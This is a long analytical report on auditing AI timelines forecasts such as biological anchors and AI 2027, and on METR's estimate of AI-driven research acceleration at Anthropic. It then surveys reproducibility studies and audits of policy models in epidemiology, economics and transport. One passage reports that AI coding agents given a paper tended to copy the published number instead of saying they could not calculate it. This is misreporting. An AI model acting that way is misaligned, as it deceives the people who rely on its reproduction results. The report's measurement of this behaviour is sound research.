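|---|---|---|
| Cotra's, with algorithms improving 30% a year | 3.6-fold | 21.6 years |
| The same, with the image study's 68% | 4.7-fold | 18.0 years |
| The same, with 200% | 8.3-fold | 13.1 years |
| All growth rates as later estimated | 10.7-fold | 11.7 years |

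Cotra's adjustment accounts for less than four of the ten years between the first and last rows, and relying on image classifiers accounts for about five. Her spending and hardware forecasts were close to what happened. She did not account for training runs getting longer, which explains some of the remaining difference.

Two critics had nearly identified the problem. The blogger nostalgebraist mainly argued that the model merely repackaged an assumption that Moore's Law, the steady improvement of computer chips, would continue, but also remarked that the algorithmic forecast had very little support. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, had two more years of data than Cotra and guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she had assumed. He also objected that she had made the model overconfident by entering key rates as single numbers instead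 of ranges. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the ones Astral Codex Ten treats as today's median.

Alexander concludes that correcting two growth rates would have produced an impressive forecast, and cites John Crox's 2025 update of Davidson's similar model, which gives 2030. This is a little too generous, because Crox also made a largely guessed cut to the compute that full automation requires. Without that cut, the date is late 2034. The 200% figure is also a disputed estimate. Nobody can check the date itself yet. Alexander rejects the 2050s because hardly any forecasters still expect AI to take that long, so he is comparing a forecast with other forecasts.

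A later objection, which may be more damaging, comes from David Schneider-Joseph, a reader whose point Alexander passes on in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. It concerns Cotra's estimate that machine-learning algorithms were about 300 times less efficient than the brain. She based it on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves, which would have given much the same figure 20 years earlier or later. If algorithms improve by 30% a year, 20 years of progress reduces the compute needed by a factor of 190, so a wrong starting point would not matter very much. At the corrected rate of 200% a year, the factor is 3.5 billion, which makes this weakness much worse.

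Another reader of Astral Codex Ten suggested that social pressure had more or less determined Cotra's final date in advance. If she had assumed faster algorithmic progress, on this view, she might have changed another input to keep the date reasonable. The reader did not accuse her of doing so deliberately, and the idea cannot be tested now.

### Grading AI 2027

AI 2027 made dated predictions about the near future, so grading could start within a year. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, graded it in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They gave each numerical prediction a pace, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast as predicted, and put overall progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

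The forecasts varied widely in accuracy. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing problems in real software, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score was 74.5%, a gain about a fifth as large as predicted. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The 80% time horizon was advancing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical timelines model run in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve in the faulty published chart.

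The overall grade also depends on how the graders average. Averaging by category gives 58% to 66%. Weighting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of the 15 predictions concern compute, which the authors consider less informative than measures of ability. That is a sensible reason to average by category, but the choice affects the projected dates. In the scenario, AI automates coding about 21 months after publication. At 58% of the scenario's pace, this would take 36 months, until spring 2028. At 84%, it would take 25 months, until spring 2027.

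The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data centres. The AI Futures Project itself estimated that the speed-up AI gives to software research was only 17% of what it had predicted. The project replied that the 17% figure was arguably too harsh. It had overestimated the speed-up at the start of 2025, so even a real improvement during the year left the speed-up far behind the forecast.

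In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the overall grade to between 70% and 90%. It no longer counted the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the missed SWE-bench prediction, which may explain some of the increase.

None of these grades directly tests what the authors believed, because their median forecasts were later than the scenario's dates and they already expected events to move somewhat more slowly than in the scenario.

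### Later, then earlier

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists both main forecasters' median forecasts for AGI, which it defines as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cover later changes to these forecasts.

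| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Forecasts when AI 2027 came out |
| July 2025 | – | 2033 | Corrections to the timelines model, and a METR trial in which AI slowed developers down |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Progress slower than the scenario (Kokotajlo), early results from a new model (Lifland) |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | – |
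| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Faster growth in time horizons, and better coding agents |
| November 2026 | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 (range across the team) | Same | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

Code corrections explain very little of this. Only Lifland's two-year move in July 2025 came even partly from corrections, and he also credits the METR trial. The bug fix shifted the timelines model's forecast by nine months. His next move, to 2035, came from replacing the model, not from a bug fix or news about AI. The large moves since January 2026 come from new measurements and the authors' judgements about them. The August update replaced an approximation in the code that ignored AI's present effect on research and could make forecasts too early, but Lifland and colleagues list this among minor changes.

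According to the AI Futures Project, some newspapers overstated the 2025 delay by comparing the old most likely year with a new median. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030.

The August update also shows that agreement between several methods can be weak evidence. The team used time horizons, revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers to forecast when coding would be fully automated. All three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo became slightly more confident. But the same people had chosen the inputs for all three, and they acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Less than three months later, they revised their forecasts sharply.

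The reason was an estimate that AI was already making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even with the team's most aggressive inputs, the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 had been less than 4%. If a rival model had put it at 20%, this one result would favour the rival by at least five to one. That would be much stronger evidence than the superhuman coder's arrival could provide for choosing between the two versions above.

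Lifland and colleagues updated the model by keeping only the simulated runs that matched the estimate. In those runs, the median date for a "superhuman AI researcher" is February 2027. That milestone is roughly the point at which a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. The February date deserves less weight than these because it comes from a small share of the model's runs, and the typical runs did not match the estimate. The team published in a hurry and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

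### How much AI speeds up research

AI 2027's progress multiplier, which covers only AI software, rises from 1.5 in early 2026 to 1.9 at the end of the year. Most of the available measurements are of something else:

| Evidence | What it covers | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| METR trial, early 2025 | Open-source developers' tasks | Below 1 (tasks took longer) |
| Later METR study | Developers' coding | 1.04 to 1.2 |
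| Anthropic survey on a September 2025 model | Coding by heavy users, self-reported | 1.25 |
| Anthropic survey, April 2026 | Staff productivity, self-reported | 4 |
| Anthropic staff, autumn 2026 | Staff productivity, informal self-reports | About 12 |
| METR assessment, autumn 2026 | Anthropic's overall progress | About 2, from all causes |

In 2025, the first trial helped push Lifland's forecast later, but the tools it tested are now nearly two years old. METR thinks the later study's result is too low, because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff may well overestimate the benefit, but Lifland and colleagues point out that a constant bias would not produce the rapid growth between the surveys.

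The newest evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) recounts that the index had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7 times its earlier level.

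The 1.7 figure covers all progress, including the part that comes from buying more chips, while the scenario's 1.9 covers only software, so the two aren't directly comparable. If half of progress comes from compute, as the April 2025 timelines model assumed, a software multiplier of 1.9 makes overall progress 1.45 times as fast, and an overall speed-up of 1.7 requires a software multiplier of 2.4. AI 2027 was therefore too slow on this measure, by about five months according to Lifland and colleagues. The same input had received the scenario's worst publicised grade nine months earlier.

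Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much researchers' labour must have increased if progress has doubled. She estimates that software must be improving two to three times as fast as before. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of that, or four to nine times. She raises this to about ten, because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, and notes that it is close to the 12 that staff report. The match is less impressive than it looks, because it depends on the equal weighting. If labour had a weight of only a third, it would have to increase by the cube, or eight to 27 times.

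Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR treats the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

These differences matter because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. A speed-up of 1.9 almost meets that threshold, while 1.4 is well short of it. Anthropic has told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment, thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed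 with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders have little basis for choosing between the two speed-up figures, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

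## Large reproduction studies and automated code checks

The audits described so far are too few and too selectively chosen to show how often AI policy models contain errors. Most began because somebody distrusted a result, and people are more likely to publicise an audit that finds a mistake. To estimate an error rate, researchers have to choose what to check by a fixed rule and report every outcome. The closest evidence of this kind comes from studies of published research.

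### Thirty highly cited AI papers

In a 2025 AAAI conference paper, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues selected the ten most cited empirical AI papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016 to reproduce. They excluded eight of the 30 because repeating them would have required new data or special hardware. They spent up to 40 hours on each of the other 22, without contacting the original authors. They reproduced half of these, six fully and five partly.

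The criteria for these labels were lenient. A paper counted as a full success if every experiment the reproducers finished supported its original conclusion, even if they left others unfinished. They finished all the experiments for only three papers. A partial success required only one matching experiment. For one such paper, they completed about eight of 68 experiments, and one matched.

They found 69 problems of 20 types. Seven types concern the code, seven the article, four the data, one the presentation of results and one the available hardware or software. (Their text gives five data types, but their table lists four, which fits the total of 20.) The most common problem, an ambiguous description of the implementation, affected 12 of the 22 papers. Problems with data did more damage. Five papers named a dataset that differed from the version online, four did not explain how the data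 were split for training and testing, and none of these papers could be reproduced even partly.

Gundersen and colleagues also conclude that the quality of code documentation hardly matters as long as authors share the code. The evidence for this is weak, because they recorded poor code documentation in only one paper. The evidence that sharing code helps is stronger. They had some success reproducing six of the seven papers that came with code and data, but only five of the 15 that came with data alone. These samples are small, so the 95% intervals for the success rates are wide, at about 49% to 97% with code and 15% to 58% without it.

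A much larger study found a similar pattern in social science. Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioral sciences*, drew a random sample of 600 papers from 62 journals, balanced across fields and years. They could get the authors' data for only about 24% of the papers. Of the papers they assessed, they reproduced 54% exactly and 74% at least approximately, according to the published abstract. "Approximately" mostly means within 15% of the original figures. The breakdown below uses their accepted manuscript, where the overall rates are about one percentage point lower.

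| Materials | AI papers, at least partly reproduced | Social science, at least approximately | Social science, exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 86% | 88% | 75% |
| Data only | 33% | 73% | 43% |
| Data that the team had to rebuild from its sources | – | 38% | 11% |

Sharing code may not cause the whole difference, since authors who share it may also be more careful.

### Code that reproduces and is still wrong

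For *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (2026), Brodeur and colleagues organised small teams to check 110 papers from 12 leading journals that require authors to share data and code. The teams reproduced the published results 85% of the time. They did not count a missing software package or a broken file path as a failure.

The reproduction teams also found coding errors in about 25% of the papers. Some authors duplicated large numbers of observations, mislabelled who received the treatment under study, or used a different statistical model from the one they described. At least one paper in ten must have reproduced correctly from faulty code, even if every paper that failed to reproduce had a coding error. The true error rate is probably higher, because the teams may have missed errors and many replication packages left out the raw data or the code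 that cleaned it.

In 23 cases, a team rewrote a paper's analysis in different statistical software. The results showed major differences for three papers and minor differences for ten.

The teams then tried reasonable alternatives, such as adding control variables or excluding outliers. Of the results that were originally statistically significant, 72% stayed significant in the same direction. The share was 78% when teams changed how they measured the main explanatory variable, but 45% when they changed how they measured the outcome.

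Most teams chose a paper from a shortlist, so the sample was not random. The journals were also unusually strict about sharing, and Brodeur and colleagues warn that their reproduction rate may therefore be close to an upper limit. Only 3.6% of teams chose a paper because they doubted its main results. More experienced teams found fewer results robust, which suggests that the 72% would have been lower if experts had checked every paper.

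### From journal papers to forecasting models

The economics papers were peer reviewed, and most of the journals have an editor who checks the data and code. Forecasting models often appear on a website without either check, which is a reason to expect more errors in them.

The programs behind AI policy models can be much shorter than those behind social science papers. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) counted an average of about 5,600 lines in the code for 48 social science papers, while the AI 2027 timelines model has about 300. If a 5,600-line program has a 25% chance of containing an error and every line is equally risky, a 300-line program has a chance of only about 1.5%. The AI 2027 code still had an error. One case is weak evidence of how often short programs contain errors, especially since critics chose this model because they doubted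 it, but it shows that short code is not necessarily correct.

The rates probably apply best to models that fit curves to data, such as METR's time horizons, because the work resembles ordinary statistics. They apply less well to simulations whose main inputs are their developers' judgements. The 72% has no direct equivalent there, because a forecast date has no threshold like the statistical significance economists check for. A shift of three years may or may not matter to a decision.

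### Rerunning and rewriting code with AI

Teams spent an average of 13 days checking each of 110 papers. AI agents, which can open files, run programs and fix errors on their own, could greatly reduce this work, but early results were poor. On PaperBench, a 2025 test of reproducing machine learning papers, the best agent scored 27% and human experts scored 41%. Agents have improved a lot since then.

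*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) tested two agents on 221 tasks using the code and data from 54 papers. For nearly all the tasks, the researchers had already run the code three times by hand and got identical results, so a wrong answer on those tasks was the agent's error. Claude Code, using Claude Opus 4.6, answered 93.4% of the tasks correctly and got everything right for 78% of the papers. Codex, using GPT-5.3-Codex, answered 62.1% of the tasks correctly and got everything right for 35.8% of the papers. Codex often failed because of missing packages or file paths that existed only on the original author's computer, while Claude Code solved all such problems without help.

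Ten of the tasks were impossible because data or code was missing. Both agents always recognised this when they had only the files. When they also had the paper, accuracy fell to 63% for Claude Code and 90% for Codex, because they tended to copy the expected number from the paper instead of reporting that they could not calculate it.

Alizadeh and colleagues then added a prompt asking for the analysis that best matched the published results. Codex fell to 60%, but Claude Code scored 70%, slightly better than its 63% with the paper alone. For Claude Code, the problem seems to be access to the answer more than the wording of the request. However, with ten tasks and three runs of each, that difference is only two answers.

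Kohler and colleagues gave their agents the harder task of writing the analysis from scratch, using the data and a description of the methods but not the original code or results. The direction of the effect matched the original for 75% to 91% of the coefficients, depending on the agent. Always guessing a positive effect would have matched 68%. More than 80% of the best agent's coefficients were within the original 95% margin of error.

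An AI model that traced the causes of the mismatches attributed them more often to vague or incorrect descriptions in the papers than to mistakes by the agents. In one case, the paper didn't explain which code number in the data stood for Democrats, and one agent guessed 100 instead of the correct 200. Human reviewers agreed that 49 of 53 flagged differences were meaningful, but confirmed the AI's explanation for only 33 of those 49. When the same agent repeated a paper, 25% to 32% of the coefficients from its earlier run changed by more than the original margin of error.

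In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 write its own code to test claims from 180 studies. It produced usable estimates for 169 studies. Of these, 80% led to the original conclusion, but only 24% were within 0.05 standard deviations of the original effect, partly because some of the data came from later replications. For 82 studies that people had also reanalysed, the AI came this close in 40% and the people in 28%. This does not mean the AI was more accurate, because the people were free to choose their own methods.

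The AI did almost as well with only a paper's abstract (22%) as with the full text (24%). This suggests that it mostly devised its own analysis rather than following the one described. To check whether a described method gives the published answer, an auditor needs an agent that follows the description.

### SciCoQA and mismatches between text and code

SciCoQA, a dataset from January 2026, tests whether language models can detect mismatches between a paper and its code. Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026) collected 81 real mismatches from complaints on the code-sharing site GitHub and from published reproduction attempts, and used GPT-5 to plant 530 more in other projects. In one of the real mismatches, the code limits two values to between 0 and 1, but the paper doesn't mention this limit.

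Each model under test received a paper and its code and was asked to list the mismatches between them. A second model then judged whether the list included the known one. GPT-5 did best, finding 45.7% of the real mismatches and 71.3% of the planted ones. An AI auditor tested on errors planted in a forecasting model will therefore probably do worse on real ones. The 45.7% may itself be too high, because Baumgärtner and Gurevych kept only real mismatches that GPT-5 could confirm when told where to look.

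To measure false alarms, the researchers took 12 papers and checked by hand every reported mismatch that was not already in the dataset. GPT-5 was wrong in 8 of 43 reports, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2 of 28, and the small open model GPT-OSS 20B in 21 of 64. Many of the correct reports identified new mismatches. Together with the known cases, these brought the total to 67, and no model found more than 60% of them.

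Models were worst at noticing steps that are in the code but missing from the paper. A model can search the code for each step the paper describes, but code also contains many details that no paper needs to mention. Longer inputs also made detection harder, so a short forecasting program should be easier to check than a typical research project.

UKP Lab's *SciCoQA* (2026) reports that an update to the dataset raised the number of real mismatches to 92, and that the best of 22 models found 46.7% of them. Liu, Zhao and colleagues got much better results in *Dude* (September 2026) by dividing the work among several agents. Some agents list the paper's claims and look for them in the code, while others list the important steps in the code and look for them in the paper. The agents then discuss doubtful cases and discard trivial ones. The counts below follow from the percentages Liu and colleagues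 report for GPT-5.4.

| Method | Real mismatches found, out of 92 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 54 | 5 |
| One agent, told to check in both directions | 59 | 11 |
| Several agents without the discussion and filtering | 69 | 24 |
| Full Dude system | 74 | 5 |

The full system used only 7% more text than the single agent. On 20 recent AI papers outside the dataset, the full system made 45 correct reports and the single agent made 29, with 3 wrong reports each.

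Liu and colleagues used a different judge model from the January test, so the rise from 46% to 59% for a single agent may not come entirely from a better model. The comparison within their own table is more reliable. They left out the newest models at the time because of the cost, and current models may do better still. One table in their paper prints the system's precision, 0.937, as its F1, a score that combines precision with the share of mismatches found. Elsewhere they give the F1 as 0.866. A tool that only compares text with code could miss this kind of inconsistency between two tables.

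### Which checks to automate

AI agents are now well suited to rerunning forecasting models, provided that they can't see the published answer and somebody confirms that they calculated their own. Kohler and colleagues confirmed this by searching the agents' scripts for results typed in as plain numbers and checking which files the agents had opened. Agents still need help when the authors leave the order of steps unclear. In *AI-Assisted Computational Reproducibility on the FABRIC Testbed*, Thareja, Ruth and colleagues (2026) found that AI cut the work to between a quarter and a sixth in three case studies from other sciences, but people had to work out the order of the analysis and which files each step needed.

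Comparing a paper's text with its code is a useful first pass, but a clean result is only moderately reassuring. Suppose a quarter of models contain one serious mismatch and the tool never raises a false alarm. If a tool that detects 46% of mismatches finds none, the chance that the model contains one falls from 25% to about 15%. With a tool that detects 80%, it falls to about 6%. SciCoQA leaves out ordinary bugs that don't conflict with the paper's description, so these detection rates may not apply to them.

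Such a tool might well have detected that the AI 2027 code never used the benchmark curve described in the write-up, because a missing step is the easiest kind of mismatch to find. The interpolation error would have been harder to detect because the write-up was too vague to contradict the code.

A computer can vary a model's inputs thousands of times with little supervision, and AI can write the code, as it did for most of ErnestScribbler's test of METR's trend. People still have to choose the alternatives, and the gap between 78% and 45% in the economics results shows how much the findings depend on that choice. People also have to decide which inputs to change together. An agent that changed only the starting horizon in the AI 2027 model would get the same strange results as the Reddit user who tried 15 nanoseconds.

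Auditors need the model's authors to answer some questions. About two-thirds of the people who checked papers for Brodeur and colleagues said contact with the original authors had improved their reports, often because the authors explained a variable or supplied missing data. An AI auditor could draft such questions, but it cannot answer them when the files lack the necessary information.

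## Audits of policy models in epidemiology, economics and transport

No AI forecasting model is known to have decided a government's policy. Models in other fields have come much closer, and outsiders checked several of them only afterwards. Three of the best-known examples are an epidemic simulation, a spreadsheet on public debt and a calculation for a British rail contract.

### CovidSim's code

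On 16 March 2020, epidemiologists at Imperial College London published Report 9, which estimated that COVID-19 could kill up to half a million people in the UK if nobody acted to slow it. The estimate came from a program, now called CovidSim, that simulates millions of individuals who go to work and school and infect one another. The University of Cambridge describes the model as one of the most commonly cited reasons for the lockdown that soon followed. The Imperial team did not release its code at first, and later published a version it had rebuilt with help from Microsoft and the code-sharing site GitHub.

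Horner and Symons (2020), in *Software engineering standards for epidemiological models*, compared the public version with standards for safety-critical software, such as aircraft controls, and found a lot to criticise. Half of its roughly 10,000 executable statements were in a single file, and about half the code had so many branching conditions that it was hard to follow. The program did little to check whether its inputs were plausible, and the team had published no specification or test plan. Horner and Symons acknowledge that scientific code often lacks some of these documents.

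In Imperial College London's *Codecheck confirms reproducibility of COVID-19 model results*, John Carmack, a well-known video game programmer who helped clean up the model's code, says that it did better under his analysis tools than a lot of more modern code. He and others found bugs, but generally in parts of the program that were switched off or never reached during a run.

Critics also reported that the program could give different answers with the same settings. In one case, a run that loaded part of its set-up from a saved file did not match a run that started from scratch, because of a mistake in how the program initialised its random numbers. Holsti explained in an online discussion of the code that one extra or missing random draw changes every later draw, which changes the result of a single run but not the average of many runs. Report 9 used only one run for each scenario, so this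 kind of variation could have affected its figures, although total deaths varied by only about 5% from one run to another.

### What the CODECHECK tested

CODECHECK is a procedure for checking the code behind a research paper, usually as part of peer review. Nüst and Eglen (2021), in *CODECHECK*, describe six steps:

1. The author submits the paper with its code and data.
2. The publisher finds a checker.
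3. The checker runs the code by following the author's instructions, and reports any problems to the author instead of fixing them.
4. The checker writes a certificate that lists which results came out and how.
5. The checker puts the certificate and files in a public archive.
6. The publisher links the certificate to the paper.

The work generally takes two to five hours, not counting computing time. It tests whether the code produces the output its authors report, but not whether the method is right for the problem.

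Stephen Eglen, a Cambridge neuroscientist and co-founder of CODECHECK, ran the public version of CovidSim. The certificate from CODECHECK (2020) is dated 29 May, more than ten weeks after Report 9. Eglen's output files were identical to those the Imperial team got from the same code, and most of the numbers were within 5% of those in Report 9. The remaining differences arose because the public version averaged ten runs instead of using one, its population file was slightly different, and the team had changed the code so that the same settings always gave the same result.

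This was good evidence that untidy code had not distorted the published results, but it did not quite test the original program, which Imperial never released publicly. Another group of researchers got access to the original and reproduced Report 9 exactly, but only on one cloud computing system, and their attempt on a Linux machine failed.

A certified model can also contain a bug. In April 2020 CODECHECK certified a rival model from the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine. Researchers who later tried to reproduce its results found an error in how it created the first infections in scenarios with government measures. It is unclear whether the certified version contained the error, but rerunning the code could not have ruled it out.

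### Reproducible but fragile

Rice, Wynne and colleagues (2020) reproduced Report 9 in *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019* and compared the model with the deaths that followed. The report's scenarios for slowing the epidemic used reproduction numbers of 2.2 and 2.4, meaning that each infected person would infect that many others if nobody were immune. The model matched the real deaths best with a value between 3.0 and 3.5. After ten rounds of unchecked infection, 3.5 gives more than 40 times as many new cases as 2.4, since (3.5 ÷ 2.4)<sup>10</sup> ≈ 43. Rice and colleagues do not consider the mismatch a failure of the model, because nobody had the right value in early March.

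They also drew attention to a surprising result in Report 9's tables that readers had largely overlooked. If the government was already isolating cases, quarantining households and keeping people over 70 apart from others, closing schools and universities as well increased total deaths. The code was working as intended. The closures delayed infections among young people, which led to a later wave that reached older people after their protection had ended.

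Researchers from Amsterdam, London and Poznań then tested how much CovidSim's results depended on its 940 inputs. With advice from the Imperial team, they narrowed these to 19 that mattered, gave each a plausible range and ran the model about 3,000 times for each of two scenarios.

| | Strict controls | Looser controls |
|---|---|---|
| Typical spread of the inputs, relative to their average | 20% | 20% |
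| Spread of predicted deaths, relative to their average | 61% | 39% |
| Amplification | About 3 times | About 2 times |
| Share of the variation due to the three most important inputs | About 50% | About 67% |

Report 9 predicted 8,700 deaths for the strict scenario. The average across the new runs was nearly twice as high, and a few runs gave five or six times as many deaths. In the looser scenario, a single run with the standard inputs reached 50,000 deaths after about 600 days, while other plausible inputs reached that number in under 200 days. Even these ranges did not match the real death count well. Varying the inputs cannot correct for a scenario that differs from what the government did, or for something important that the model leaves out.

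Peter Coveney, one of the researchers, told the University of Amsterdam (2020) that the Imperial team had done the best job possible under the circumstances. He wants modellers to run such programs many times with varied inputs and report a range of results, as climate scientists do.

The fragility affects the detailed comparisons between policies much more than the headline estimate of deaths if nothing was done. Rice and colleagues point out that COVID-19 killed about 1% of those infected. If 80% of 70 million people caught it, 560,000 would die, so simple arithmetic was enough to show that doing nothing would be disastrous. Ministers did need a simulation to estimate how many deaths a particular set of measures would prevent, but a single number was misleading for that purpose.

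### The debt spreadsheet

In 2010 the Harvard economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published *Growth in a Time of Debt*. They grouped the years since 1946 in 20 advanced economies by each country's public debt as a share of GDP. They reported that growth averaged about 3% to 4% a year when debt was below 90% of GDP and −0.1% when it was above that level.

US congressman Paul Ryan's 2013 budget plan, which the House of Representatives passed, called Reinhart and Rogoff's paper "conclusive empirical evidence" that debt above 90% of GDP harms growth, and cited no other research on the question. George Osborne, the UK's finance minister, and Olli Rehn, a senior European Commission official, also often cited their work. Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013) give these examples in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth*, the critique that overturned the −0.1% figure.

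Herndon and colleagues, at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, first tried to reproduce the result from the data on Reinhart and Rogoff's website, but the site did not give the exact series, years and methods used in the paper. They asked Reinhart and Rogoff for help and received the working spreadsheet on 4 April 2013, about three years after the original paper was published. They posted their critique eleven days later. They calculated that growth averaged 2.2% when public debt was above 90% of GDP.

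The most famous mistake was a formula that averaged rows 30 to 44 of the spreadsheet instead of 30 to 49, which left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. The error was one of the less important problems. Reinhart and Rogoff (2013) calculated the effect of each correction in *Errata*, and the last row of the table below adds the critics' figure.

| Version | Average growth with debt above 90% |
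|---|---|
| Published in 2010 | −0.1% |
| Blank cells filled in | 0.0% |
| Five missing countries restored | 0.3% |
| New Zealand's figures for 1948 and 1949 added | 1.0% |
| The same, with a different data series for New Zealand | 2.0% |
| Herndon and colleagues' method | 2.2% |

The formula error therefore accounts for 0.3 of the 2.3 percentage points between the first row and the last, or about 13%. Nearly all the rest comes from excluded years and weighting, whose effects can't be neatly separated.

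The effect of omitting New Zealand's data depends on how the averages are weighted. Reinhart and Rogoff's calculation left out 1946 to 1949, when New Zealand had high debt and annual growth was 7.7%, 11.9%, −9.9% and 10.8%. That left one high-debt year, 1951, when the economy shrank by 7.6%. They averaged each country's years first and then averaged the countries, so this one year counted as much as the UK's 19 high-debt years. Including all five years raises New Zealand's average to 2.6%, which alone adds about 1.5 points to the published seven-country average. Herndon and colleagues gave every year equal weight, so the four missing years make little difference in their calculation.

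The exclusions reduced the effect of the formula error. Australia and Canada had high debt only in the late 1940s and 1950, and the spreadsheet already excluded those years. Of the five countries that the formula missed, only Belgium could change the high-debt average.

### Reinhart and Rogoff's reply

Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the formula error at once. In *Reinhart and Rogoff Respond to Criticism*, they thanked their critics for the correction but denied that it significantly affected the paper's central message. They also denied excluding data selectively. They had left out Spain's growth from 1959 to 1980, for example, because they could not reconcile the available data, and restoring it changed only the low-debt group. But they gave no such reason in the 2010 paper for leaving out New Zealand's fast-growing years while keeping four high-debt years for the United States, three of them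 recession years.

Reinhart and Rogoff also objected, fairly, that the critics had ignored the paper's medians, which a single extreme year affects much less than it affects averages. The 2010 paper claimed that when debt was above 90%, median growth was about one point lower and average growth was several points lower. The corrected tables partly support the claim about medians but not the one about averages. Median growth above 90% is 1.0 point lower than in the 60% to 90% group with the original New Zealand data, and 0.4 points lower with the other series. The gap in average growth was 2.9 points in the original paper and falls to 1.5 or 0.4.

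Both sides treated debt as the cause and slow growth as the effect, although recessions also push up debt by reducing tax revenue. Herndon and colleagues accepted this assumption for the sake of the replication, and correcting the spreadsheet could not test it.

In *FAQ on Herndon, Ash and Pollin's Critique*, Rogoff (2013) accused the three of misrepresentation and complained that he and Reinhart had received their paper only on the day of its release. titotal's audit of AI 2027 went more smoothly, partly because Lifland helped check it.

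### The West Coast rail franchise

In August 2012 the UK's Department for Transport announced that FirstGroup would replace Virgin as the operator of the main line between London, north-west England and Scotland, on a contract of about 13 years. Both companies had promised the government large payments that depended on growing passenger numbers. The department required each bidder's parent company to provide a loan as security, with larger loans for riskier bids.

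Officials calculated the size of these loans with a model the department had built for another purpose. Its results were in 2010 prices, but officials treated them as actual cash amounts. At 2.5% inflation, £100 million in 2010 prices is about £145 million in 2025 prices, so the calculated loans were far too small. Officials then used their judgement to adjust the results and treated the two bidders inconsistently. They settled on £190 million for FirstGroup and £40 million for Virgin.

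The bidders did not have the model, so they could not check the calculation. Virgin took the department to court, and officials discovered the mistakes while preparing their defence. On 3 October, seven weeks after the announcement, the government cancelled the award. It expected to pay the bidders about £40 million for their wasted costs.

An inquiry led by the businessman Sam Laidlaw blamed weak quality assurance and unclear responsibility as well as the technical error. The Treasury then reviewed the important models in every department, and that review led to the Aqua Book, the government's guide to checking models.

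### Lessons for AI forecasting

Auditors need the working files more than the published data. Economists could not reproduce Reinhart and Rogoff's debt result from data on a public website, but with the spreadsheet they needed only eleven days. Developers of AI forecasts have often been more open than Reinhart and Rogoff were. The AI 2027 code was public from the start, although METR still doesn't release the individual human completion times it uses to estimate task lengths.

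Testing one change at a time can be misleading. In the New Zealand figures, the exclusions had a large effect mainly because of the weighting. The AI 2027 model had a similar interaction, because superexponential growth hid most of the effect of the two forecasters' very different thresholds.

The rail case shows the risk of using a model outside its original purpose. Forecasters take a similar risk when they extend METR's curve from tasks that take hours to tasks that take months or years. Officials in the rail case also made adjustments, much as AI forecasters do when they move from a model's output to their own overall forecast. Such adjustments can improve a forecast, as Lifland's did, but outsiders can assess them only if the forecaster publishes the model's output, the overall forecast and the reasons for the difference.

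A sensitivity study like the one on CovidSim would be easy to run on an AI forecasting model. The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, compared with CovidSim's 940, and an ordinary computer can handle thousands of runs. Choosing the parameter ranges would be much harder. Doctors can measure how long a patient takes to become infectious, but there are no such measurements for AI research taste, so the spread of results would depend mainly on how uncertain the modellers thought they were.

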